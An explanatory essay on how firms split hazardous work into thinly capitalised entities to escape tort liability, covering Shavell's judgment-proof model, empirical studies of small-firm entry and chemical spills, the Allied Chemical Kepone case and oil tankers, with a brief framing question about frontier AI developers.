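# Separating hazardous work from a company's assets to avoid liability, and whether frontier AI developers could do it

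## How limited liability leaves harm unpaid

Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it. If the company owes more than it owns, its creditors divide its assets, and the owners keep their other property. The rule protects individual owners and also parent companies, which are companies that hold another company's shares. In *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court recognized a general principle of corporate law that a parent is not liable for the acts of its subsidiaries.

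A tort claimant is someone injured by a company they never agreed to deal with, and so had no chance to bargain with for protection. A company is judgment-proof when a court could award tort claimants more than the company can pay from its insurance and the assets left after prior creditors are paid. Part of the harm then goes unpaid. A company can become judgment-proof through bad luck or by planning. One way to plan for it is asset partitioning, which means dividing a business among legal entities so that claims against one cannot reach the assets of the others. This lets an owner leave the dangerous work in a thin company, an entity whose assets and insurance fall far below the harm it could cause.

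Training a frontier AI model means running very large computations over data to produce a general-purpose system near the limit of current capability. Deploying it means letting customers or the developer's own staff use it. Partition matters here because such a model might do, or help someone do, more damage than its developer could pay for, and the developer could try to place either activity in a company that owns little else.

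### Why lenders fare better than tort claimants

Limited liability costs lenders rather little. Hansmann and Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that anyone who contracts with a company can look at its net assets first and adjust the terms. A bank lending to a subsidiary can charge more for the risk, ask the parent for a guarantee, or take security, which is a right to seize particular property if the borrower defaults. A bank can even contract for rights to assets that the separation between companies puts out of an injured neighbour's reach. *The New Corporate Web* (2015) describes corporate groups in which one entity's assets serve as collateral for another's debts, and in which a single creditor is the main lender to most of the group.

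The neighbour has none of these options. The company's owners alone decide how much property to expose to tort claims, and nobody charges them for exposing less.

The order in which creditors are paid makes the shortfall worse. In a US bankruptcy, secured creditors take the value of their collateral first, and tort claimants share what remains with the other unsecured creditors. LoPucki's *Death of Liability* (1996) gives the example of a debtor whose only asset is worth $100,000 and carries an $80,000 mortgage. If a court then enters a judgment that exceeds the debtor's insurance by $400,000, the mortgage lender takes $80,000 and the injured person gets $20,000, or 5% of the uninsured amount. LoPucki would prefer to pay involuntary creditors before secured ones, but also presents the defence of the current order, which is that lenders would withdraw if a single judgment could wipe out their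 security, and without the lender's money the debtor would not have owned the asset. In practice, the share of US bankruptcy liquidations that paid unsecured creditors anything had fallen to 20% by 1976 and to 5% by 1991–92. Those figures cover bankruptcies in general, so they do not show how often a debtor arranged the outcome.

Some harm goes unpaid without a bankruptcy case, because victims can settle for less when a firm couldn't pay the full damages. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm with $10m of seizable assets and $50m of insurance that does $150m of harm, and a victim with a two-in-three chance of winning at trial. Going to trial is worth $40m on average (two-thirds of the $60m available), so the victim accepts an offer of $45m. If the victim could also have collected from the owners' other property, the victim would have held out for $100m (two-thirds of the $150m).

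### Shavell's judgment-proof model

The economist Steven Shavell worked out what this does to safety. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, has a potential injurer choose a level of care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). Write h for the harm an accident would do and A for the injurer's assets. The best level of care for everyone taken together minimises

x + p(x)h,

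the cost of care plus the expected harm. At that level the last dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. But an injurer cannot pay more than it has. A company that cares only about its average outcome (economists call it risk-neutral) therefore minimises

x + p(x) × min(h, A),

where min(h, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If A is below h, the company stops spending on care too early, and the poorer it is the earlier it stops.

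Take an accident that does $1,000m of harm. A precaution costing $4m would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. That saves $10m of expected harm, so it is well worth having. Whether a company buys it depends on what the company stands to lose:

| Company's assets | Expected damages without the precaution | Expected damages with it | Saving | Takes the $4m precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $2m | $1m | $1m | No |
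| $400m | $8m | $4m | $4m | Indifferent |
| $1,000m | $20m | $10m | $10m | Yes |

The break-even point is $400m, because 1% of $400m is the $4m that the precaution costs. The law puts no ceiling on liability here, but the thin company can pay no more than its $100m. A statutory cap (a ceiling on damages set by legislation) would limit what a company pays in the same way.

In Shavell's model, an injurer with few assets takes too little care and is also too willing to engage in the activity at all. Suppose the operation is worth $5m to its owner. Even with the precaution, its total cost to society is $14m ($4m for the precaution and $10m in expected harm), so nobody should run it. The thin company still goes ahead because it expects to pay only $2m in damages.

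The thin company has little reason to buy insurance to fill the gap. A fairly priced policy for the full $1,000m would cost $20m without the precaution, and $18m of that would cover harm the company would otherwise never have to pay for. Shavell shows that a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no cover, and that a risk-averse one buys none if its assets are low enough. Actual firms do insure, though often for modest sums. An Aetna underwriter told Hansmann and Kraakman in 1990 that Aetna's roughly 350,000 policies for ordinary businesses were split about evenly among limits of $300,000, $500,000 and $1m per accident, and that about 2.5% of the firms carried an additional $5m or more.

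A legislature can impose compulsory cover, requiring a company to hold insurance, a bond or other proof of funds before it begins a hazardous activity. Shavell argues that the effect depends on whether the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. If the insurer can check, it can cut the premium from $20m to $10m for a company that has taken the precaution, and any company that can afford the premium will spend $4m on the precaution to save $10m. If the insurer cannot check, the premium is the same with or without the precaution. A company with $500m, which would have taken the precaution to protect its own money, then has nothing at risk and skips it.

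All of this assumes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell short of a legal standard, so taking the precaution frees it from liability. The precaution then saves it 2% of its assets instead of 1%, which lowers the break-even point in the example to $200m, but the company with $100m still would not take the precaution.

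### Beard's objection

Shavell treated care as effort, such as attentiveness, that doesn't reduce the injurer's assets, but much industrial safety costs money. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that this changes the result. Under strict liability, an injurer who might go bankrupt may take too little care or too much. This is because money spent on safety is no longer available to claimants if the accident happens anyway, so a company near insolvency funds part of its safety with money that would otherwise go to them.

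Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put the two versions side by side. In Beard's, once the company cannot pay in full, it minimises

x + p(x)(A − x),

so that an extra dollar of care really costs it only 1 − p(x) dollars. The discount equals the probability of an accident. In the example that probability is 1% with the precaution in place, so the discount on a $4m precaution is $40,000, and the break-even point moves from $400m to $396m.

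Real overspending requires a likely accident and company assets fairly close in value to the harm. Suppose a company with $900m faces the same $1,000m accident, and a $150m precaution would cut its probability from 60% to 50%. The precaution is a waste because it saves only $100m of expected harm. Without it, the company expects to lose 60% of $900m, which is $540m. With it, the company spends $150m and expects to lose half of the remaining $750m, for a total of $525m, so it buys the precaution.

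So Beard is right about the theory, but the objection matters little for thinly capitalized companies that run small risks of very large accidents. Miceli and Segerson find that injurers with the fewest assets still take too little care, and that overspending on care occurs only within a range of higher asset levels. Shavell had noted this effect in a footnote and called it "not important". Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, think the effect of being judgment-proof on care is an empirical question, which seems fair for companies already in distress. Miceli and Segerson add that where lawsuits are expensive, a company may spend so much on safety that it has too little left to be worth suing.

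### Forms of partition

The most commonly described arrangement is a subsidiary. The parent holds all the shares, takes the profits and appoints the board, while the subsidiary runs the plant and owes the damages. Hansmann and Kraakman, relying on an unpublished Harvard paper, report that this was the main method of limiting liability in the tobacco and hazardous waste industries. They note that Philip Morris said it had created its holding company partly to insulate each business from liabilities arising in the others. They also explain why an owner might want many small companies instead of one. When a taxi firm adds a cab, people injured by its other cabs can claim against the new one too, unless each cab is owned by a separate company.

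LoPucki describes how a company can instead leave the hazard where it is and move its valuable property. In his example, Operations, Inc. makes and sells the products and owns all the shares of Finance, Inc. Operations sells its customers' unpaid bills to Finance, which borrows from a bank to pay for them. Operations then passes the spare cash to its shareholders. People injured by the products can win judgments against Operations and seize its shares in Finance, but those shares are worth only what is left after Finance has repaid the bank.

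In a spin-off, the parent gives the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders. The two companies start with the same owners, but neither owns the other, and the parent gives up control along with the risk. A company that uses a contractor never owns the hazardous operation; it pays a separately owned firm to do the work. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that in pharmaceuticals, small firms could develop and first market new drugs, then sell a product line to a large company once it had proved safe. Such arrangements lose economies of scale and sometimes good management, so they are worthwhile only where the damages avoided exceed these losses.

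A business can avoid liability through secured borrowing, without setting up a second operating company. It pledges its property for debts as large as the property's sale value, so anyone who later wins a judgment against it has nothing left to seize. LoPucki considered this the most common strategy, used chiefly by small businesses whose lenders insist on security anyway. Large creditworthy companies can usually borrow without pledging property and tend to use subsidiaries instead. A company that combines secured borrowing with subsidiaries can defeat its liability entirely.

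Owners can avoid paying for harms that take years to appear by liquidating the company early. They run the business, pay out the profits and dissolve the company before anyone falls ill. When Hansmann and Kraakman wrote, state law commonly let claimants pursue former shareholders for three to five years after dissolution, and many industrial diseases take longer than that to appear. Ringleb and Wiggins, whose 1990 study tracked small firms in hazardous industries, also expected the judgment-proof problem to be most severe when harm is delayed. Mason and Swanson call the strategy looting, and point to abandoned waste sites in the United States with an estimated clean-up cost of $100 billion. But they also report that the legal scholar Mark Roe thought liquidation would be uncommon because of how managers run modern corporations.

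### Legal routes through a partition

A court pierces the corporate veil when it makes an owner pay a company's debts because the owner abused the company's separate legal identity. In *Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court described the test as misuse of the corporate form for wrongful purposes, most notably fraud. Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* calls the doctrine the most litigated issue in corporate law and among the least understood. *The Three Justifications for Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) describes courts' reasoning in particular cases as close to incoherent, but suggests that a rational pattern lies underneath. Wanting to limit one's liability does not count as abuse. LoPucki quotes a federal appeals court that held in 1992 that limited liability is "intended precisely to protect a parent corporation whose subsidiary goes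 broke".

A court can hold a parent directly liable without piercing the corporate veil, because the parent pays for its own conduct in running the subsidiary's hazardous operations. *Bestfoods* applied this idea to pollution, and other courts have applied it in other contexts. In a 2007 case against Clark USA, the parent of an oil refiner, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a parent can be liable for controlling its subsidiary's budget. According to PLANSPONSOR's *Company May be Held Liable for Budget Cuts' Safety Effects* (2007), the parent must have imposed a budget strategy by its own specific direction, gone beyond an owner's ordinary control and disregarded the subsidiary's interests. In England, 1,826 Zambians living near the Nchanga copper mine sued the mine's parent, Vedanta, over toxic discharges into their rivers. The UK Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a parent can owe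 a duty of care to people whom a foreign subsidiary harms, according to Cambridge University Press's *Parent Companies can have a Duty of Care* (2019). A parent therefore protects itself best by staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions, even where it has the money and expertise to improve them.

Successor liability passes to whoever buys the business. Many US state courts have held that a buyer who continues the seller's product line takes on liability for injuries from that line, although the rules vary a good deal by state. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if the owners can sell the machines and land separately, rather than as an operating business, no buyer takes on the liability.

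A court can reverse a company's transfer of assets as fraudulent if the company meant to defeat its creditors, or if the transfer left it unable to pay them and brought no fair value in return. Paying one genuine creditor ahead of another does not qualify, because cancelling a real debt counts as value. LoPucki describes the procedure as burdensome and reversals as relatively rare. Hansmann and Kraakman expect courts to block an owner's attempt to shield assets after an injury, or once large damages have plainly become likely. An owner who divided the business years earlier, at a fair price, is therefore much safer.

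## Small firms entering hazardous industries, 1967 to 1980

An owner has the most time to rearrange a business when the harm takes decades to appear. A worker who breathes in a carcinogen at thirty may fall ill at fifty-five, and the owner can divide, sell or close the company before anyone has a claim against it. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies had responded to liability in this way. They argued that the size of the eventual damages gives a company a strong incentive to avoid paying, and that the long gap between exposure and disease gives it many ways to do so.

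The problem with liability is that it depends on an injury. A factory inspector can fine a company for the dust in its air today, but a court can do little for workers until they are ill. For this reason, Ringleb and Wiggins (2002) call the attractiveness of liability "somewhat superficial" in the summary of a reprint of *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*.

The study focused on vertical divestiture, in which a manufacturer gives up one stage of production. If that stage exposes workers to a carcinogen, the manufacturer can close it and buy the half-finished material from a small specialist, which then employs the exposed workers and owes them any damages. In a well-known case, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company in 1973. If many manufacturers did the same, new small firms should have appeared fastest in the most dangerous industries.

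### The regression and its result

To test this, Ringleb and Wiggins studied the years 1967 to 1980, because US liability rules changed in the early 1970s and sharply raised the damages a company might have to pay its workers. They used a regression (a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with others) to explain the entry of small firms. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) reports that they measured an industry's hazard by how often its workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens.

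Hansmann and Kraakman report that the rate at which small firms formed rose noticeably in the hazardous industries compared with overall industrial trends, and Van ’t Veld and colleagues call the association between hazard and small-firm entry strong. Comparing with overall trends removes the effect of anything that encouraged small businesses everywhere, such as easier credit, so the cause must have acted mainly on the hazardous industries.

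The size of the effect is much less certain. Later writers often credit the study with finding a 20% increase in the number of small corporations, but that figure is not in the abstract of the 1990 article, the summary of the 2002 reprint, or the accounts by Hansmann and Kraakman and by van ’t Veld and colleagues. It is safer to cite the study for the direction of the effect than for its size. Even if the 20% figure is correct, the change in the law may not have caused the increase that followed it.

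Ringleb and Wiggins were fairly cautious, concluding that divestiture "may be a significant problem". Hansmann and Kraakman went further, citing the study for the claim that, over the previous 25 years, a very large proportion of the small firms entering all hazardous industries did so mainly to avoid liability for harm to consumers, employees and the environment. The data don't support a claim that strong. They cover only 14 years and measure danger only to workers, and we cannot tell from entry rates why anyone started a firm. Their footnote to the claim is more accurate, because it mentions only the faster formation of small firms.

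Workers also differ from tort claimants in the strict sense, because they agreed to work for the company and could in principle have asked for higher pay for the risk. This difference may be small for diseases that develop slowly, since workers can't bargain over a cancer risk they don't know about. Even so, the study is indirect evidence about strangers such as neighbours.

### Who owned the new firms

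Hansmann and Kraakman also noticed that the study did not report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones and how many were free-standing. The increase could therefore have come from different events. A chemical company might have put one of its workshops into a subsidiary, or closed it and bought from an independent supplier. Or somebody with no connection to any large company might have started a firm because they saw a chance to make money.

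Whether a small firm is a subsidiary or an independent supplier matters for safety as well as for the count. When a parent company moves a workshop into a subsidiary, the same managers can keep running the same equipment, and the only change is that less property is open to claims. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that if a business can divide itself into subsidiaries at no cost, limited liability never makes the business as a whole too small. An independent supplier, by contrast, may be too small to produce cheaply or to afford good safety staff.

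Avoiding liability does not always produce small firms, either. Hansmann and Kraakman expect limited liability to make some firms too large. These firms run a small risk of damages far beyond their value, as in a disaster like the one at Bhopal in India, and their chance of an accident grows faster than their output as they expand. The owners already stand to lose their whole investment in an accident, and most of the extra expected harm from expansion falls on other people. So in an industry whose main danger is a rare catastrophe, a lack of new small firms would be weak evidence that firms were not avoiding liability.

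*Organizational Responses To Legal Liability* (Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, 1992) provides more direct evidence on whether large companies were giving up stages of production. It found that firms facing legal exposure were more likely to choose production that was not vertically integrated, meaning that they carried out fewer stages themselves, and that small firms' production in the industry increased. These findings fit the divestiture explanation better than the entry of small firms alone does. But they do not independently confirm it, because Ringleb worked on both studies and, according to van ’t Veld and colleagues, both used the same data. The economists Pat Akey and Ian Appel later studied subsidiaries and their parents directly, using records of toxic releases from plants in many industries.

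### Entry by firms that can pay

New firms can enter after liability rises even if nobody is avoiding anything. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows this with a model in which every firm can pay every claim in full. In one example, an accident at a firm with output y does damage of

b + βy²,

where b is the part of the damage that is the same at any output and β sets how steeply the rest climbs. Given the production costs in the example, competition pushes each firm towards an output of √(b/β). If a change in the law makes β four times as large, the best output for a firm halves. Prices also rise, so customers buy less, but unless total sales fall by half or more, the industry will need more firms than before.

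Hamilton concludes that entry after an increase in liability is not sufficient evidence of divestiture. This is logically right, but the model produces the result only if the change in the law raises β. If it raised b instead, each firm would grow. Hamilton shows only that the pattern of the 1970s is consistent with a rise in β. Establishing that explanation would still require showing that the new rules raised the cost of large accidents more steeply than that of small ones.

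Safety regulation is another possible explanation. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, close to the change in liability rules, and the costs of complying with it presumably fell most heavily on industries with dangerous workplaces. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 1999) mentions that the federal safety agency required larger companies handling dangerous chemicals to prepare formal emergency plans but excused smaller ones. Such exemptions could draw dangerous work into small firms regardless of what the courts did. But compliance can also cost a small firm more per worker, which would discourage entry, so the net effect of regulation is hard to guess.

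### Liability as a disadvantage of scale

The judgment-proof problem could fill an industry with small firms even if no large company divided itself. Van ’t Veld and colleagues argue this using a model of competition between firms of different sizes. They assume at first that large firms have no advantage in production or in preventing accidents. Each unit of equipment can cause an accident, and a firm that cannot pay for the damage goes bankrupt.

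Suppose that a unit of equipment costs $1m, that investors want a return of 10% a year, and that each unit causes an accident once in a thousand years on average. An accident does $100m of harm. Without liability, every firm needs to earn $100,000 a year on each unit. With liability, the cost depends on the size of the firm:

| Units owned | Accidents per year | Firm's loss in an accident | Expected loss per unit | Earnings needed per unit |
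|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | $1m | $1,000 | $101,000 |
| 50 | 0.05 | $50m | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 | $100m | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 200 | 0.2 | $100m | $100,000 | $200,000 |

A firm with 50 units loses all 50 if one of them causes an accident, while a one-unit firm loses only that unit, so the one-unit firm can charge less. In the model's competitive equilibrium, only the smallest firms survive.

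Escaping liability is central to this explanation, unlike Hamilton's, but the firms that escape it are newcomers or small competitors instead of parts of a large company. Van 't Veld and colleagues offer it as a complement to divestiture, partly because Barney and colleagues had found that vertical integration fell. Divestiture and the entry of small firms probably worked together, since a manufacturer is more likely to buy a dangerous component from small suppliers when they can sell it for less than it costs to make in-house.

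The result changes if large firms are much better at preventing accidents. Suppose a 200-unit firm has such good engineers that it causes no more accidents in total than a one-unit firm, which causes 0.001 a year. The large firm's expected loss is then $100,000 a year, or $500 per unit, compared with $1,000 for the small firm. Van ’t Veld and colleagues prove that liability always favours large firms when doubling a firm's size at least halves its accident rate per unit. They also show that whenever liability moves a competitive industry towards larger firms, imposing it makes society better off.

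There is no such guarantee when liability shifts an industry towards small firms that cannot pay damages. These firms may have higher production costs or more accidents and still win customers, because other people bear part of the harm. Society can then end up worse off than with no liability at all. On this account, the important fact about a hazardous industry is how much safer its large firms are than its small ones, which entry data don't show.

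Van 't Veld and colleagues also reply to Beard, who had argued that a company near insolvency may overspend on safety because the money would otherwise go to claimants. They answer that owners who look ahead will pay any spare money out to themselves as dividends. Every dollar spent on safety then costs the owners a full dollar. At least for companies financed entirely by shareholders, this restores Shavell's conclusion that a company that cannot pay in full takes too little care.

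### Closing before the claims arrive

Owners can take out the equipment as well as the spare cash by looting the company, which Mason and Swanson define as liquidating it before the claims arrive. In their model, looting is the owners' best choice when revenue comes early, the costs of harm come late, and leaving the industry costs little compared with the early profits. Leaving is expensive if the equipment has little resale value or if the owners would give up good business.

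Suppose a plant's workers will begin to fall ill 20 years after it opens, with claims larger than the company's assets. If former shareholders stay liable for five years after a company dissolves, the owners need to close it by year 15 to avoid the claims. If the plant is then earning $1m a year and its equipment would sell for $8m, the owners do better to close, leaving interest aside, because staying open would bring in only $5m before the claimants took the equipment. They would do better to stay open if the equipment was so specialised that it would sell for only $3m, or if the plant earned $2m a year.

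The typical candidate for this strategy is therefore a firm that uses a lot of labour and has equipment it can easily sell. A company with a large purpose-built plant would lose too much by leaving early. The strategy should be more common in some hazardous industries than in others, even when their diseases take equally long to appear.

Looting also makes the entry figures harder to interpret. If owners close a small firm every 15 years and start another, the number of new firms goes up while the number in operation stays the same. High entry could then mean that dangerous work was moving into small firms, or that small firms already doing it were being replaced more often. A researcher would have to track exits as well as entries to tell which.

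### Chemical spills under state laws

Alberini and Austin tested the idea on harm that appears immediately. They used the "mini-Superfund" laws, under which US states make polluters clean up contaminated sites that the federal Superfund programme does not prioritise. In 1987, 27 states held polluters strictly liable, and 40 did by 1995. The other states had to prove negligence. Alberini and Austin counted the people injured each year in chemical spills at plants in every state and the District of Columbia, an average of about 13 per state.

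Alberini and Austin found that states were more likely to adopt strict liability if they had already had many spills and injuries. When they modelled that decision and used the predicted chance of adoption in place of the law itself, a state with strict liability had roughly half as many injuries as a similar state without it. Without this adjustment, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as comparable states without it, and still about 40% more after allowing for fixed differences between states.

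Alberini and Austin then looked at plant size. In strict-liability states, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, and the number of larger plants made no difference. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries, and the number of small plants had no statistically clear effect. They took this as support for the idea that strict liability had led firms to spin off risky production or delegate it to smaller firms, a tendency they described as fairly widespread. In their earlier work on how often spills occur, small firms had also seemed to cause a disproportionate number of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability. For halogenated solvents, the liability rule did not further explain how often spills occurred.

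The published version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* draws a more modest conclusion than the 1999 draft. It repeats that strict liability reduces the frequency and severity of releases, and says that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but adds that their number "has not necessarily grown" in response to the liability laws. The draft had inferred spin-offs from the link between small plants and injuries. But that link can change without any new firms, for example if a large manufacturer sends its most dangerous work to an established small supplier, or if an existing small firm takes on riskier work because it has little to lose.

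The published conclusion keeps the idea that danger moves towards small firms but drops the stronger suggestion that new small firms are formed to take it on. It therefore offers little support for the entry that Ringleb and Wiggins found, though it does not refute it. The injuries in their study took years to appear, and liability rose sharply in the early 1970s. Chemical spills hurt people immediately, and the state laws added to an existing federal one, so owners had less to gain by founding a new company and less time to close it before claims arrived.

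The plant-size estimates are also somewhat fragile. When Alberini and Austin allowed for fixed differences between states but not for each state's choice of law, a 1% increase in small plants was associated with about 5% more injuries, and a 1% increase in large plants with about 7% fewer. These numbers are hard to believe. They probably arise because states with many small plants also have many large ones, which makes the two effects difficult to separate. Alberini and Austin also had to drop some variables to get the final model to run. They had no state figures on assets, so they defined small by the number of employees, and a plant with 15 workers counted as small even if its parent company was very rich.

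Alberini and Austin give a good reason to reject safety rules that vary with plant size as the cause of their result. Lighter rules for small plants would apply under both kinds of liability law, but in the negligence states injuries were associated with large plants. National entry figures cannot support the same argument for the 1970s, because the liability rules and the safety rules changed at about the same time.

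### Weak liability or too much protection for owners

Hansmann and Kraakman report that Ringleb and Wiggins concluded from their results that tort liability may not be a good way to control hazardous industry. If companies can move hazardous work into firms that will be unable to pay damages, or will have closed, a government does better to act before anyone is hurt, for example by inspecting workplaces or limiting exposure.

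Hansmann and Kraakman replied that one could as easily, and perhaps more obviously, conclude that limited liability needed re-examining. They proposed that shareholders pay whatever tort damages the company cannot, each in proportion to their holding. If a company with $100m owed $1,000m, someone with 1% of the shares would owe 1% of the $900m shortfall, or $9m. Lenders and other creditors who chose to deal with the company would still have no claim on its owners. *Limited Liability in California* describes a precedent in that state, which had proportional unlimited liability for shareholders until a revised corporate code removed it.

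Hansmann and Kraakman say that the merits of limited liability depend on facts that are hard to establish from the available evidence, and that its defenders should now have to justify it. They judge compulsory insurance, easier veil piercing and wider personal liability for directors all inferior to making shareholders pay. They accept that their own rule has a limit, because a shareholder without enough money can go bankrupt too.

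The spill results count somewhat against the pessimistic view of liability, because strict liability may have roughly halved injuries even though some dangerous work moved to small firms. But those injuries were immediate, and the case against liability is strongest for diseases that appear after the company no longer exists.

For those diseases, how much the rule that Hansmann and Kraakman propose would have recovered depends on the split between subsidiaries and independent firms, which Ringleb and Wiggins did not report. If most of the new firms were subsidiaries, the rule would have reached the money of the larger companies that owned them. If most were independent firms whose owners had modest savings, it would have recovered little, and the case for controlling the hazard before anyone fell ill would be much stronger.

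## Contracting out the hazard: Kepone and oil tankers

When a manufacturer hires an outside firm to do its dangerous work, claimants can pursue the manufacturer only as the firm's customer, not as its parent company. Allied Chemical's 1973 Kepone contract is often cited as an example of a company doing this to escape liability, but Allied had other reasons for signing it and still paid millions of dollars.

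### Allied Chemical and Life Science Products

Allied sold Kepone mainly in Europe, for use on potatoes, and had made it since 1966 in a small unit at Hopewell, Virginia. According to the United States Tax Court's *Allied-Signal v. Commissioner* (1992), on 30 November 1973 it signed a contract with Life Science Products. The owners of Life Science were William Moore, a former research director at Allied, and Virgil Hundtofte, who had managed Allied's Hopewell plant. (Former employees of a larger company also founded Character.AI, a chatbot developer.)

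It was a tolling contract, under which a customer pays a processor a fee per unit to work on materials the customer owns. According to *Criminal Prosecutions in Environmental Law* (Bacigal and Bacigal, 1987), Allied also agreed to finance the production equipment, supply the raw materials, buy the entire output and buy out Life Science if it could not continue. Moore and Hundtofte used their homes and life insurance to secure a $175,000 loan, and started production in a converted petrol station in early 1974. They had a lot to lose, but far less than the harm a pesticide plant could cause.

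Kepone dust lay inches deep on the tables where the workers ate lunch. When a batch went wrong, staff flushed it into the sewer, sometimes a thousand pounds at a time, and the chemical killed the bacteria that the town's sewage works relied on. City and state officials discussed suspending production in March 1975, but let it continue after Moore allegedly hinted that the plant would never reopen if it closed. The state health department closed the plant in July, after a doctor sent a sick worker's blood for testing. As many as 62 current and former employees had Kepone poisoning. In December the governor closed the James River to fishing.

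Life Science became insolvent when the plant closed. Alberini and Austin, relying on a 1989 account, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency fined it $3.8m and never collected, because the company was worth only $32. The fine may have been smaller, though still far more than the company could pay. Time's *Bad News for Polluters* gave $3.8m as the most that Life Science and its two owners could face if convicted on all counts. That fits the 153 pollution counts against them, which at $25,000 each come to $3.825m. In *Allied Chemical, the Kepone Incident, and the Settlements* (Merhige, Gasch and colleagues, 1995), a retrospective by the case's judge, its prosecutor and lawyers from both sides, one of Allied's lawyers recalled a criminal fine of $3m for the company and $25,000 for each owner.

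### What Allied paid, and on what ground

The prosecutor, William Cummings, told the 1995 panel that he went looking for "deeper pockets" once Life Science was bankrupt. He found them at Allied, and also found evidence in its files about the company's own plant. A grand jury charged Allied with 940 counts of illegal discharge from its Hopewell complex between 1971 and 1974. Of these, 628 concerned only two chemicals other than Kepone, both used in making wire.

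Allied pleaded no contest to the 940 counts, so it accepted punishment without making an admission that claimants could use in civil suits. Judge Robert Merhige imposed the maximum fine of $13.24m. Time's *$13 Million Reminder* called this the toughest sentence any corporation had received in a pollution case. Merhige later cut the fine to $5m after Allied agreed to put $8m into an environmental fund for Virginia. Bacigal and Bacigal thought Allied would save $4m by deducting the payment from its taxable income, but the Tax Court refused the deduction and an appeal court upheld the refusal (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995).

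The grand jury also charged Allied over Life Science's discharges, but those charges failed. The prosecution argued that Life Science was a mere instrument of Allied, which had financed it, supplied it and bought everything it made. Moore testified that all its money came from Allied. Merhige still dismissed 144 counts, which could have cost Allied $3.6m at $25,000 each. He compared Allied to a drug manufacturer, which has to warn doctors about a drug but can rely on them to warn other people. He also acquitted Allied of conspiracy because the evidence left him with a reasonable doubt.

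Allied's main payments were:

| Payment | Amount | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $5m | Allied's own discharges, 1971–74 |
| Virginia environmental fund | $8m | Paid to reduce that fine |
| State of Virginia and city of Hopewell | $5.25m | Settlement over Kepone costs and civil penalties |
| Personal injury suits | $3m | Settlement |
| Cleaning up the Life Science site | $0.8m | Voluntary, at the state's request |

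Allied also settled with fishermen, and the judge recalled that some of the settlements were fairly substantial. Bacigal and Bacigal put the total, including legal expenses, well above $30m.

The contract therefore protected Allied from conviction for what Life Science did, but not from the consequences of running its own plant, which accounted for $13m. It is harder to tell how much the contract helped in the civil cases, because Allied settled them and no court decided whether it owed the money. Bacigal and Bacigal say the acquittal left the claimants little chance of recovering from Allied, so it could settle more than $200m of injury claims for $3m. They think Allied paid even that mainly to avoid the cost of a trial.

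Robert Smith, who represented the injured workers, remembered the end of the case differently. He said his side obtained a document warning Allied's board that people at the Hopewell contractor were sick, along with the board's reply that production should continue. After that the case ended quickly. Such a document would support a claim against Allied for its own conduct, whatever its legal relationship with Life Science. The small settlement is also a poor measure of the contract's value, because lawyers often claim far more than they expect to win.

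There is little evidence that Allied signed the contract to avoid liability. It wanted the Hopewell site for plastics and was leaving the pesticide business. It had moved the division responsible for Kepone to Texas in 1972 and 1973, and Moore did not want to relocate. Smith recalled from Allied's files that the company had considered a European producer but chose Life Science because it was cheaper. Tolling was also common in the chemical industry, and other companies had made Kepone for Allied under such contracts since the late 1950s, long before the rise in liability that Ringleb and Wiggins studied. The promise to buy out Life Science would be strange if Allied's main aim had been to separate itself from the work.

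Avoiding regulation is a more plausible motive, though the evidence for it concerns Allied's own plant. Cummings described a memo in which Hundtofte, while still at Allied, recognised that the company had to report its toxic discharges but worried that doing so would lead to an expensive treatment facility. Allied's managers decided to do nothing. Handing over production would have removed that problem, but nobody on the panel said that this was Allied's reason.

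### Tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks 2002) reports that Exxon agreed to restore the environment at a cost of about $2bn and paid more than $300m in private settlements. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

The Act raised the federal limit on a tanker owner's liability. The old limit was generally $150 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's size, with a minimum of $250,000. The new limit was $1,200 per gross ton, with a minimum of $10m. For a tanker of 100,000 gross tons, the limit rose from $15m to $120m. The Act also let states set their own liability rules. All 23 coastal states had such laws, and Brooks counts 20 that set no limit on corporate liability, although a few of these capped one type of damages. Jin (1999) concludes that shipowners had to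 assume uncapped liability for most if not all spills in US waters.

Faure explains that the international oil pollution conventions, which other countries had joined but the United States had not, placed strict but limited liability on the tanker owner. This is a form of channeling, which directs all liability for an accident to one party.

Shipowners could respond to unlimited liability by putting each tanker in its own company, as a taxi firm can do with its cabs. After a wreck, claimants may then have only the sunken ship and its insurance to collect from. An 1851 law once gave shipowners much the same protection by limiting their liability to the value of the ship and its cargo after the accident. In 1989 the trade association for independent tanker owners warned Congress that unlimited liability would drive out large, responsible carriers and leave the trade to single-ship companies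 with few assets.

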